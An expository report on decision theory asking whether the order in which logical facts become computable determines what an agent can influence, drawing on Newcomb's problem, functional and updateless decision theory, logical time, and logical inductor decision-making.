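# Whether the Order in Which Facts Become Computable Determines What an Agent Can Influence

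## Choosing when others can compute your choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. It must separate what the agent's choice can influence from what the agent must take as given. This is usually easy. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can influence whether she gets wet but not the weather. Logical facts, which are fixed by mathematics or a program's code, are harder to place. Examples include a distant digit of pi and the output of a deterministic program (one with no randomness) on a given input. Nobody can change such a fact, but discovering it takes work, and different reasoners discover it at different times.

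One view, which this report calls the order view, is that the order in which facts become computable determines what an agent can influence. On this view, an agent cannot influence anything it has already computed or holds with near certainty before it chooses, and it should hold those facts fixed when comparing options. This seems like common sense when applied to pi, but it is contentious when the logical fact is someone else's calculation of what the agent will do.

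### The agent as a program

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, a program S that receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. If S is deterministic, then "S returns Y on input X" is a logical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Anyone who has the code and the input can work out Y long before the agent reaches the situation, by running S, running a different program that always gives the same answers, or finding a shortcut.

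This conflicts with the usual picture of an agent that acts on the world from outside. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare someone playing a video game, who can treat the game as a function from button presses to results, with an agent that is part of its environment, whose choice is one more fact about that environment. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that a deterministic agent will take exactly one action, so it needs some account of what "would happen" if it took another. If it already knew its choice for certain, the standard formula would break down, because conditioning on an action with probability zero means dividing zero by zero. In practice, agents mostly avoid this problem because they are still computing their choice while they make it.

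A predictor can work on people even though they are not programs in any obvious sense and nobody has their source code. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes predictors that need only present-day technology and use ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose. They would be far from perfect, but the next example shows that they would not have to be very accurate.

### Newcomb's problem

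The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, which Nozick (1969) first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and forecast its choice. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; otherwise, it left that box empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent knows all of this, and nobody can alter the boxes now.

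| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. It recommends one-boxing, because one-boxers almost always find the million. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates that, with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The argument also works with a much less accurate predictor. If R is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever R × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is true when R is above 50.05%.

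Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. It recommends two-boxing, because nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. If the box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be computed in several places at once. The theory recommends one-boxing because an accurate model of the agent in the predictor's head gives the same output as the agent. When an agent following the theory imagines two-boxing, it also imagines the prediction changing to match. It therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, though by different reasoning.

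Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy, a complete plan of which output to give on which input, that looks best from an earlier state of knowledge. The agent still takes into account possibilities that it later rules out. It also one-boxes, because from that earlier standpoint the policy of one-boxing goes together with a full box. The theory is closely related to functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that their preferred version of functional decision theory also has the agent choose among policies.

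After 57 years there is no consensus, as Neal remarks. One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists usually reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, that the problem rewards irrationality. On this view, a sensible person might cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, but once the boxes are in place the rational act is to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor pays for the choice it foresees, however the agent arrives at it, and that an agent does have some control over what it chooses. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that one-boxers do better in any sense that settles the question. Schwarz notes that in a version where both boxes are transparent, anyone facing a given pair of boxes always leaves with more by taking both. One-boxers come out ahead only if we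 also count the fact that the boxes they face contain more money.

Neal defends two-boxing in every version that could be staged today, but makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which Neal thinks would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind (roughly, that whatever runs the right process has the experience), the simulation would also be conscious, so someone deliberating in front of the boxes could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice does cause the contents of the box, and causal decision theory recommends taking only one. So even if she knows that the prediction comes before the person's choice, she cannot conclude from this alone that it has already been made. This argument depends on a contested view of consciousness, and it would not apply to a predictor that reached its forecast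 by some shorter route than simulation.

### Knowing the axioms without knowing the digit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about the output of a computer running a program you know. You might be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss you did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. You might also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and you have not done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, which you can remove by thinking, and even a reasoner who accepts every axiom of arithmetic can have it. An agent facing a predictor can have it too, if it has the predictor's whole program but has not yet worked out what the program outputs.

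Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If the digit is a 7, then A implies B in the logician's sense, because A cannot be true while B is false. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of B, even without computing the digit. If the digit is not a 7, similar reasoning requires them to give B a probability of zero. A sensible person who has not looked would give B a probability of about one in ten, which breaks the rules in both cases. Leonard Savage complained in the 1960s that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking (1967) took up Savage's complaint.

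*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) traces the demand for certainty about every logical truth to the best-known arguments for the probability rules. One of these, the Dutch book argument, shows that anyone who breaks the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money in every logically possible world. Hacking proposed counting instead the worlds that the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning, an idea Pettigrew develops. A first-year student halfway through a truth table can then be unsure of a logical truth without being irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a different remedy, the logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to logical sentences much as a market sets prices, and which no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit.

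In Pettigrew's account, working out a proof rules out worlds the agent had considered possible, just as seeing a goat in front of you does. This gives the order view some support, because people ordinarily take what they have seen as given when they choose, and it would be odd not to do the same with what they have calculated. But the account is about belief. Whether an agent should also leave the ruled-out worlds out when it compares its options is a separate question, and an updateless agent keeps them in.

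### Three senses of influence

The disputes above conflate three relations between a choice and a fact: the choice may cause the fact, the two may correlate, or the fact may depend logically on the choice.

The difference between the first two is the familiar statistical difference between association and causal effect. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states it for a population of agents who smoke or do not smoke, where A is the act and U the utility. The association is the average utility among those who smoke minus the average among those who do not, E(U | A = 1) − E(U | A = 0). The causal effect is the average if everyone were made to smoke minus the average if everyone were made to abstain, E(U(1)) − E(U(0)). In a stock example, the smoking lesion, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless.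 Smokers therefore die more often than non-smokers, but making everyone smoke would cause no additional deaths. An agent who abstains gains some evidence that it lacks the lesion, but gives up the pleasure of smoking.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate logical dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but their answers match because both compute the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is mere correlation, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris. Functional decision theorists think an agent's choice is linked to the prediction in Newcomb's problem as the two answers are linked, but that smoking is linked to the lesion only as the two colors are. They therefore one-box and smoke. They point out that even a causal agent would sign a contract to one-box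 before the predictor made its prediction, but would refuse a contract that forbade it to smoke. A causal theorist can explain this difference without adding logical dependence to causation and correlation, since the contract precedes the prediction and so can cause it, while no contract can affect the lesion.

Logical dependence is also the least well understood of the three. Asking what would follow if a deterministic program gave a different output involves a counterlogical, which is a supposition that is mathematically impossible, such as a digit of pi being different. Schwarz argues that in classical logic everything follows from a falsehood, so if the agent's function in fact outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "two boxes" implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for working out which facts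 depend logically on which. But they reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture that no one has yet proved or refuted, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be a contradiction.

The reply is partly right, but mathematicians seem able to reason comfortably from the conjecture only because they don't know whether it is false. A mathematician who has just refuted it can no longer reason from it as easily, and an agent that has computed a predictor's output may be in the same position. The order view is appealing largely because it would let an agent suppose different values for the logical facts it has not yet worked out, without having to do so for the ones it has.

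Whether an agent influences a fact can depend on which of the three relations is meant. From here on, "influence" could mean any of them until a particular argument specifies one.

In a prisoner's dilemma with Soares and Fallenstein's numbers, you and a rival each choose to cooperate or defect. You get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Your rival has delegated the choice to a program, which ran last night, and its answer is in a sealed envelope on the table. You started thinking about the problem this morning.

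You can't influence the envelope's contents in the causal sense. If p is the chance that it contains "cooperate", then cooperating is worth 2p to you and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so you defect. But if you are also a program, and last night's program was an exact copy of you with the same input, the two answers must match. The only possible results are then 2 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect, and a functional decision theorist would have you cooperate. If last night's program only checked whether some digit of pi was even, your choice doesn't influence the envelope's contents in any of the three senses.

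Clock time doesn't distinguish these cases, since in all of them the program stopped before you started. Logical time might. It is an informal ordering in which one computation comes before another if the second can use its result, and you have not yet used anything in the envelope. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) raises the same puzzle about any program whose output is "already" determined, and observes that the agent may not be able to work out a determined output. But you might be able to work this one out, because you have your rival's code and the whole morning. You could trace through the code line by line until you know what it printed before choosing. Can you still affect that output, even though the program has already run?

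## What it means for one fact to be computed before another

If you trace through your rival's code before choosing, your choice can depend on what is in the envelope, so the program's output comes before your choice in logical time as well as in clock time. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) introduces logical time with a game of chess.

Suppose you are thinking of moving your bishop. You play the game forward in your head, lose after a few moves, and leave the bishop where it is. The losing game never takes place on a board, so it has no date, but your actual move depends on how it came out. Demski therefore counts you as logically later than the imagined game. Similarly, an agent that tries to predict something is trying to be logically later than it. Two agents trying to predict each other are competing to be later, although Demski notes that being earlier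 is sometimes better. Demski also suggests that an agent can treat a rival who has had less time to think as an earlier round of the same game.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Demski's other example is harder to place. In Yudkowsky's (2016) version of *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, you are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. You are both perfectly selfish. The driver will take you to town if you will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when you get there, but he won't bother to sue you if you don't. He is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who, according to Scientific American's *A Look Tells All*, catalogued more than 10,000 combinations of facial movements that reveal what a person feels. He asks whether you will pay. If you say yes without meaning it, he can tell, and he drives away.

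Once you are in town, you have no selfish reason to pay. A causal agent knows that when it arrives, it will think that nothing it does can put it back in the desert. It therefore knows that it won't pay, can't honestly say that it will, and dies. An evidential agent also dies, because once it can see the town, paying would give it no further evidence that it had been rescued. An updateless agent chooses the policy of paying in town because agents with that policy are rescued, and it follows the policy when it arrives.

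Ekman reads your face before you decide whether to pay by the clock, but the logical order is less clear. In Demski's account, Ekman relies on his experience of other people, whose thinking resembles yours. This works because of a general fact about how expressions go with behavior, which comes before the reading in logical time and much earlier than anything you do. Yudkowsky emphasizes your decision instead. What your algorithm outputs in town determines both whether you pay and what you know in the desert about whether you will. Your face reveals that knowledge, so Ekman's reading depends on a decision that comes later by the clock.

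A commenter on Demski's post describes a variant as the original motivation for the term "logical time". Ekman has just caught you lying, and you want a second chance. Repeating the promise won't help, because you are still the person who lied. You need to show him that you have considered and learned from earlier versions of yourself who lied and died. You also need to show that you won't decide against paying as you think during the drive, since thinking moves you later in logical time. The commenter wonders when two agents would have reason to use the same notion of logical time.

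Demski treats the idea as an informal aid to intuition and warns readers not to take it too seriously. The only attempts to define it that interest Demski are formal work on logical causality, and Demski thinks the idea adds nothing to that work. This attitude is reasonable for a figure of speech, but the order view uses the idea as a rule about what an agent should hold fixed. An agent can't follow that rule without knowing which facts come before its choice.

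### Garrabrant's past, future and separated facts

In 2018, Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, offered a related picture in which the world is a network, with arrows running from each fact to the facts it helps determine, and you are one of the nodes. Your past is everything with a path of arrows leading to you, and your future is everything you have a path to. Garrabrant thinks of the past as what you observe and the future as what you control. All other facts are separated from you, so someone working out the whole network could evaluate them before or after you without changing the result. This past is narrower than the historical one, because an ancient event that has left no trace in your observations or in the way you think might as well count as separated.

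Garrabrant claims that ordinary probability suits only the separated facts. You don't need it for your past, because you know your past. It fails for your future, because the usual arguments for the rules of probability assume that your beliefs about a fact don't change it. Garrabrant's example is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." It is true if you assign it 0.3, but false if you assign it 0.8 or even 0.5. Your probability determines whether the sentence is true, but it always misses the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) by at least 1/2.

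Philosophers have found a similar problem in beliefs that have nothing to do with logic. In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr imagines a reliable yoga teacher who tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it. Suppose your confidence in succeeding, conditional on the teacher being right, was 0.5 before you heard this. The standard rule for updating on evidence then requires you to be 0.5 confident now. If you measure inaccuracy by the squared gap between confidence and truth, yours will be 0.25 whether you succeed or fail. It would be zero if you were certain of success, which would guarantee that you succeed, or certain of failure, which would guarantee that you fail. Someone who chose beliefs for their accuracy, as people choose actions for their results, would therefore break the rule.

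Carr would keep the rule but give up the usual explanation, that following it is a way of aiming at the truth. Michael Caie concludes from related cases that breaking the probability rules can be rational. So Garrabrant seems right that the usual arguments do not cover facts your beliefs control, but this does not show that the rules fail for those facts, and Carr thinks they still hold.

Some readers of Garrabrant's proposal objected that it implies we know everything in our past. One of them pointed out that detectives and historians would then have no work. When someone tosses a coin and covers it, for example, you have seen the toss but not the result. A defender replied that Garrabrant defined "past" as what you have observed. Garrabrant had also suggested splitting a partly observed fact into an observed part, which is in your past, and an unobserved part, which is separated from you.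 But this doesn't always work. Suppose someone picks a coin's bias at random and you watch a few tosses. You still don't know the bias, but it helped determine the tosses you saw, so it has a path to you.

The coin shows that a fact can be in your past in Garrabrant's sense without being settled for you. The order view needs to rule out the reverse case, in which a fact is settled for you but in your future. A network of this kind rules it out because its arrows never form a loop, so a fact with a path to you can't also have a path from you. But the hitchhiker who has reached town seems to face such a fact. She can see that she is in town, and on Yudkowsky's analysis she is there only because of what she will do about the $1,000.

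### Four meanings of "computed earlier"

Writers on logical time use at least four orderings, often without distinguishing them. One fact might come before another because:

- it has a shorter proof;
- the program that computes it takes fewer steps;
- a particular reasoner becomes nearly certain of it at an earlier stage;
- it is upstream in a graph of dependence, with a path of arrows leading from it to the other fact.

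One of Demski's toy models uses proof length. In it, a machine proves every theorem in order of length, and a theorem's logical time is the time at which it is proved. The idea of a stage comes from reasoners such as the logical inductor. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the inductor as setting a price for each sentence on day n while a slow deductive process reveals more theorems, so a fact might be unsettled on day 10 and settled on day 1,000. Functional decision theory uses dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent imagine changes in exactly the things that depend on the output of its decision procedure.

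In the chess example, the imagined game comes before the move under all of these meanings, but in other cases the meanings can give different orders. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, one at a time, then takes only the opaque box if the total is even and both boxes if it is odd. The predictor has read the agent's code and knows the formula for such sums, n(n + 1)/2. It calculates that 1,000,000 × 1,000,001 / 2 = 500,000,500,000, which is even, so it puts the million in the opaque box.

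| Meaning of "earlier" | Which comes first? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter proof | The forecast | Its proof is one short calculation. A proof of the choice must also go through the million additions or establish the formula. |
| Less running time | The forecast | The predictor needs a few operations, the agent about a million. |
| Earlier stage of one reasoner | The forecast | A reasoner running both programs side by side sees the predictor finish first. |
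| Upstream in a graph of dependence | Not the forecast | The agent never uses the forecast, and the predictor chose its formula to match the agent's code. |

*Operationalizing FDT*, an attempt to make functional decision theory precise, would draw an arrow from "my algorithm one-boxes" to "there is a million in the box". Someone else might draw arrows from the arithmetical fact about the sum to both the choice and the forecast, in which case neither comes before the other. An arrow from the forecast to the choice would be wrong on either account. An agent that orders facts by running time would conclude that the forecast was already fixed when it chose, but an agent that orders them by dependence would not.

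The example also counts against Demski's claim that an early predictor must give up some accuracy. Demski argues that any method other than running the agent's computation has some chance of failing, so the agent's choice always adds a little information, and the prediction and the choice can't each depend completely on the other. This seems right for a predictor like Ekman, who goes by experience. But the formula gives exactly the same total as the million additions, so a shortcut can predict a simple enough agent both early and perfectly.

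### Why a short proof is not enough

Garrabrant once conjectured that when "if A then B" has a much shorter proof than "if A then not B", B is what would happen if A were true. Dependence would then be largely a matter of proof length, which would be convenient because proofs are well understood.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which this fails. The agent can take action 1, which yields 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent and 0 otherwise, or action 2, which yields 5. It takes action 1 only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 would yield 10. Nearly every mathematician thinks the axioms are consistent, so it is natural to say that action 1 would yield 10.

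But Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. To see why, suppose that it takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. The axioms must then be consistent, since otherwise action 1 would have given 0. The agent's search must also have succeeded, since otherwise it would have taken action 2. So there is a proof that action 1 gives 10, and therefore also a proof that the agent takes action 1. It follows that if we add the supposition to the axioms, the enlarged set proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that can happen only if the enlarged set is inconsistent, so Peano arithmetic refutes the supposition. In fact the agent finds no proof that action 1 gives 10, takes action 2 and gets 5.

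The proof is valid, but it works backward from the action to the success of the search, even though the search produces the action. When we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1, we normally hold fixed what led up to the action and follow its consequences forward. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the conjecture by reasoning from additional axioms, including the consistency of Peano arithmetic. The new version handles this example, but another counterexample refutes it.

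Proof length also depends on the reasoner's axioms. Demski describes a predictor with stronger axioms than the agent, which give the predictor a shorter proof of what the agent will do. The agent goes by proof length and concludes that the predictor comes earlier and that it can't influence the predictor. But Demski observes that, seen from outside, agents who act as if they controlled the predictor could do better.

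A dependence graph matches intuition better, but nobody has a general method for drawing one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that functional decision theory would need something like a formal theory of logical causality. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss one approach based on graphs and another based on proof search.

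*Operationalizing FDT* suggests inferring the arrows from a reasoner's probabilities, much as statisticians infer causes from correlations. This works only while the reasoner is unsure of the facts, because a fact with probability 0 or 1 isn't correlated with anything. The proposed remedy is to use the reasoner's probabilities from an earlier stage, perhaps an earlier day of a logical inductor, or to check whether the shortest proofs of two facts share structure. Either way, the graph depends on one of the orderings it was supposed to improve on.

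### The order view as an argument

With these distinctions in hand, we can state the order view as an argument with three premises:

1. The ordering premise: facts can be ranked by when they become computable.
2. The independence premise: a fact computed before a decision does not depend on that decision.
3. The fixity premise: when comparing options, an agent should hold fixed whatever does not depend on its decision.

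It follows that an agent should hold fixed whatever it computed before deciding. The argument is valid only if "depend" means the same thing in the second and third premises. If it means causal dependence, the independence premise is hard to deny, since a choice can't cause a calculation that has already finished. But the fixity premise then amounts to causal decision theory, which one-boxers reject. If it means logical dependence, the fixity premise appeals much more to a functional decision theorist, but the independence premise becomes doubtful. In the example of the million additions, the forecast comes before the choice in order of running time but still depends on it, at least as *Operationalizing FDT* would draw the arrows.

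Each premise has its own difficult cases. The ordering premise is hard to apply when two programs each try to compute what the other will do, or when reasoners settle the same facts in different orders. The hardest case for the independence premise is a slow predictor, because the agent has time to work out the whole prediction before choosing. A bet on a digit of pi challenges the fixity premise. A predictor asks you for money after the digit has come out against you, but it would have paid you if the digit had come out the other way and you were the sort of agent who pays when asked. The digit doesn't depend on you in any sense, yet an updateless agent may decline to hold it fixed.

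### Being fixed and being treated as fixed

The order view claims that a settled fact would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. Computing a fact earlier doesn't make it more fixed, because every logical fact is fixed, including the output of the agent's own program. The advice to treat settled facts as fixed when comparing options is separate, and someone could accept either the claim or the advice without the other. For example, a farmer who sells one sack of wheat lowers the market price by a tiny amount, so the price does depend on her choice, but she is right to treat it as fixed.

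In the hitchhiker problem, *Operationalizing FDT* values rescue at 1,000 and sets the cost of paying at 1. If the hitchhiker holds fixed that she is in town, refusing is worth 1,000 and paying is worth 999, so she refuses. If she instead sets aside what she has seen and asks what follows from each answer to "does my algorithm pay?", paying is still worth 999 but refusing is worth 0, because Ekman would have left her in the desert. The choice of method therefore decides whether she pays. It makes no difference in an ordinary causal problem, where the effects of an action lie in the future and the agent hasn't observed them yet.

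An agent that treats settled facts as fixed still doesn't have to reason about what would follow if a calculation it has already checked had a different result, even if some of those facts do depend on its choice. But a driver who knew the agent would follow this advice in town would never give it a ride there.

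## How a logical inductor comes to treat facts as settled

In most of the examples so far, a reasoner either knows a logical fact or doesn't. Logical induction also describes the states in between. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every logical sentence each day, and that probability can approach certainty long before anyone proves the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues meant this as a theory of belief, and it doesn't include a rule for choosing actions. If we add the obvious rule, an agent that follows it treats facts as fixed once they are settled.

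### A market in logical sentences

A logical inductor works alongside a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of theorems each day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof has 500 characters therefore first appears on day 500, even if it seemed obvious earlier.

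The inductor is a sequence of price lists, one for each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents on day n represents 75% confidence in the sentence that day.

Traders are programs that look at the prices so far and place orders. They may run for longer each day, but the number of steps they take on day n can grow only polynomially (as n² or n³, for example). They can also sell shares they don't own, and then owe $1 for each one that turns out to be true. Suppose the prices are 90 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", 5 cents for "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and 98 cents for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2", and sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one in Goldbach's conjecture, at a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process has published "1 + 1 = 2", the four shares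 are worth $4, so the trader is ahead by $0.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false. Before then, the published theorems don't rule out that 1 + 1 ≠ 2, in which case the trader could be down by as much as $6.47.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. To test for exploitation, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings each day in every way consistent with the theorems published by that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem is published, the trader's possible loss grows by 50 cents a day. From then on every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit.

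Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader, then finds prices at which that trader can make almost no profit. To guarantee that such prices exist, they require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise a sentence like "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because traders could all buy at 49 cents and all sell at 50. With the requirement, the inductor's prices for a series of such sentences approach 50 cents.

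### How a sentence becomes settled

The most important theorem here is provability induction. If a program can quickly write out a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n, written Pₙ(φₙ), approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are extremely long. If the price kept falling below 0.95, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share each time, waiting for the proof, making at least 5 cents and starting again.

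Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Anyone can prove it for a particular input by running the program. The inductor eventually learns the pattern, and by day n it is nearly certain that the output for input n will be 0, 1 or 2, even if the run won't finish for another million days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

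When there is no such pattern, the inductor relies on frequencies. Consider the sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7". If no trader can compute or predict the digit by day n, the price should be about 10%. If the price were usually 7%, a trader could profit by buying shares in many such sentences, since about one in ten would pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues choose digit positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for the traders to compute the digits in time. Each price stays near 10% until the digit can be computed, and eventually goes to 0% or 100%.

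Every sentence's price converges in this way, but only provable sentences converge to 1 and only refutable ones to 0. If a program halts, its output is provable, so an inductor eventually settles that output, including when the program represents an agent's own decision.

These guarantees apply only in the long run. If someone replaced all the prices on day 23 with nonsense, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because no trader could make unlimited profits from one bad day. A price near 1 on a particular day therefore doesn't guarantee that the sentence is true. The order view counts near certainty as settled, so it could count a false sentence as settled.

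An inductor also learns to trust its later prices. Its price for a sentence today is close to the price it expects that sentence to have on a later day. By the self-trust theorem, roughly, today's price for a sentence, conditional on the inductor later pricing it above 95%, is at least about 95%, even if its ordinary price today is low. The exact theorem blurs the 95% threshold slightly, because a sharp one would give the wrong answer for sentences about the inductor's own future prices. If the earlier stage already regards the later stage as better informed, it seems reasonable to let the later stage act on what it knows.

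### Choosing by conditional expectation

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) examines an agent that uses an inductor to make decisions. On day n, the agent takes the action a that maximizes Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = a], where Aₙ is its action, Uₙ is its utility, and Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on that day. This is evidential decision theory with the inductor's prices as probabilities.

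The rule works well for bets on pi. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent choosing between 0.6 for certain and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. The only recommendation from Bayesian decision theory is to compute the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. An agent with a well-trained inductor would expect 0.5 from the digit and take the 0.6. If it computed the digit and got a 1, it would choose the digit instead.

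But if the agent becomes certain of what it will do, the rule can require dividing by zero, as Soares and Fallenstein pointed out. They expected the same difficulty for an updateless agent that evaluates policies by conditioning on its own output. Garrabrant and colleagues define every conditional price as 1 when the condition has a price of 0, on the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues can't guarantee that an inductor will have sensible prices conditional on suppositions it has already refuted.

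Being almost certain can also lead an agent to choose badly. In Garrabrant's version of a standard puzzle, the agent takes either 5 or 10, and its utility is the number it takes divided by 10. It should take the 10, but with some logical inductors it takes the 5 forever. This can happen if one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to make conditional bets, which are void if their condition turns out false. The trader bets that the utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes the 5 and 0 if it takes the 10, so the agent takes the 5. The bet about the 5 is then correct and the bet about the 10 is void, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

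A commenter suggested adding rich traders who would always give each action some chance. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't be enough, because the first trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10. He added that an inductor giving probability 1 to everything already proved would get this example right, but the method doesn't cover cases where the agent can't prove what each action would yield.

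Garrabrant considers forced exploration instead. If the price of "the agent takes the 5" falls below a small number ε, say 0.01, the agent takes the 5, and likewise for the 10. It then has some experience of both actions, and learns to take the 10 about 99% of the time.

### Why settled facts drop out of the comparison

With exploration, each action keeps a price of at least about ε, so we can calculate how much the price of another fact could change when we suppose the agent takes that action. In the table, the agent takes the 5 with probability 0.01, the settled fact has a price of 0.9999, and the unsettled fact has a price of 0.5. Each fact is as strongly correlated with taking the 5 as those prices allow.

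| Fact and supposed action | Price of action with fact true | Price of action with fact false | Price of fact, given action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, take the 5 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Settled, take the 10 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsettled, take the 5 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsettled, take the 10 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Switching the supposed action changes the settled fact's price by at most 0.01, but can change the unsettled fact's price by about 0.5. In general, if prices obey the usual rules of probability, a fact priced at 1 − δ has a price of at least 1 − δ/ε given an action. As δ shrinks to zero, the fact has almost the same price whichever action we suppose. Any utility that comes from the fact alone then adds the same amount to both options and doesn't affect the choice.

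Conditional prices lead the agent to hold settled facts fixed without being told to. This is the argument from logical induction to the order view.

How close to 1 a price must be depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem assigns a price of 0.9999 to the opaque box being full, and two-boxes only when it explores, 1% of the time. If it expects the box to be empty only when it two-boxes, then the box has a 1% chance of being empty given two-boxing. The agent therefore expects $10,000 less from the opaque box if it two-boxes, which outweighs the extra $1,000. The price must be above 0.99999 to guarantee that the remaining doubt won't affect its choice.

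A more serious difficulty is that the argument applies to every settled fact, whatever that fact depends on. It applies equally to a digit of pi and to the hitchhiker's knowledge that she has reached town, where it leads her to refuse to pay. The argument shows that an agent following this rule will treat settled facts as fixed, but not that those facts are independent of its choice.

### A reward for being expected to take the 5

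Garrabrant's first obstacle is that an agent can't observe what would have followed from actions it didn't take. Exploration is meant to provide a substitute, but it fails when the agent's payoff depends on a prediction. Suppose the utility becomes

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The agent still gets slightly more for taking the 10, but it gets far more if the inductor predicted that it would take the 5. This resembles Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor is the agent's own inductor on the same day, so the predictor and the agent have the same information.

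| Price of "the agent takes the 5" | Utility of taking the 5 | Utility of taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The agent would do well to take the 5 almost every time, for a utility of about 0.104. But an inductor learns its own current prices, so the price in the left-hand column is settled when the agent chooses. The inductor also cannot predict when the agent will explore, so the price is no higher on the days when the agent explores the 5. At any given price, the 10 gives 0.005 more utility. An agent that began by taking the 5 would find that its occasional 10s gave more utility, and would switch. The inductor would then learn to expect the 10, and the agent would end up with about 0.011.

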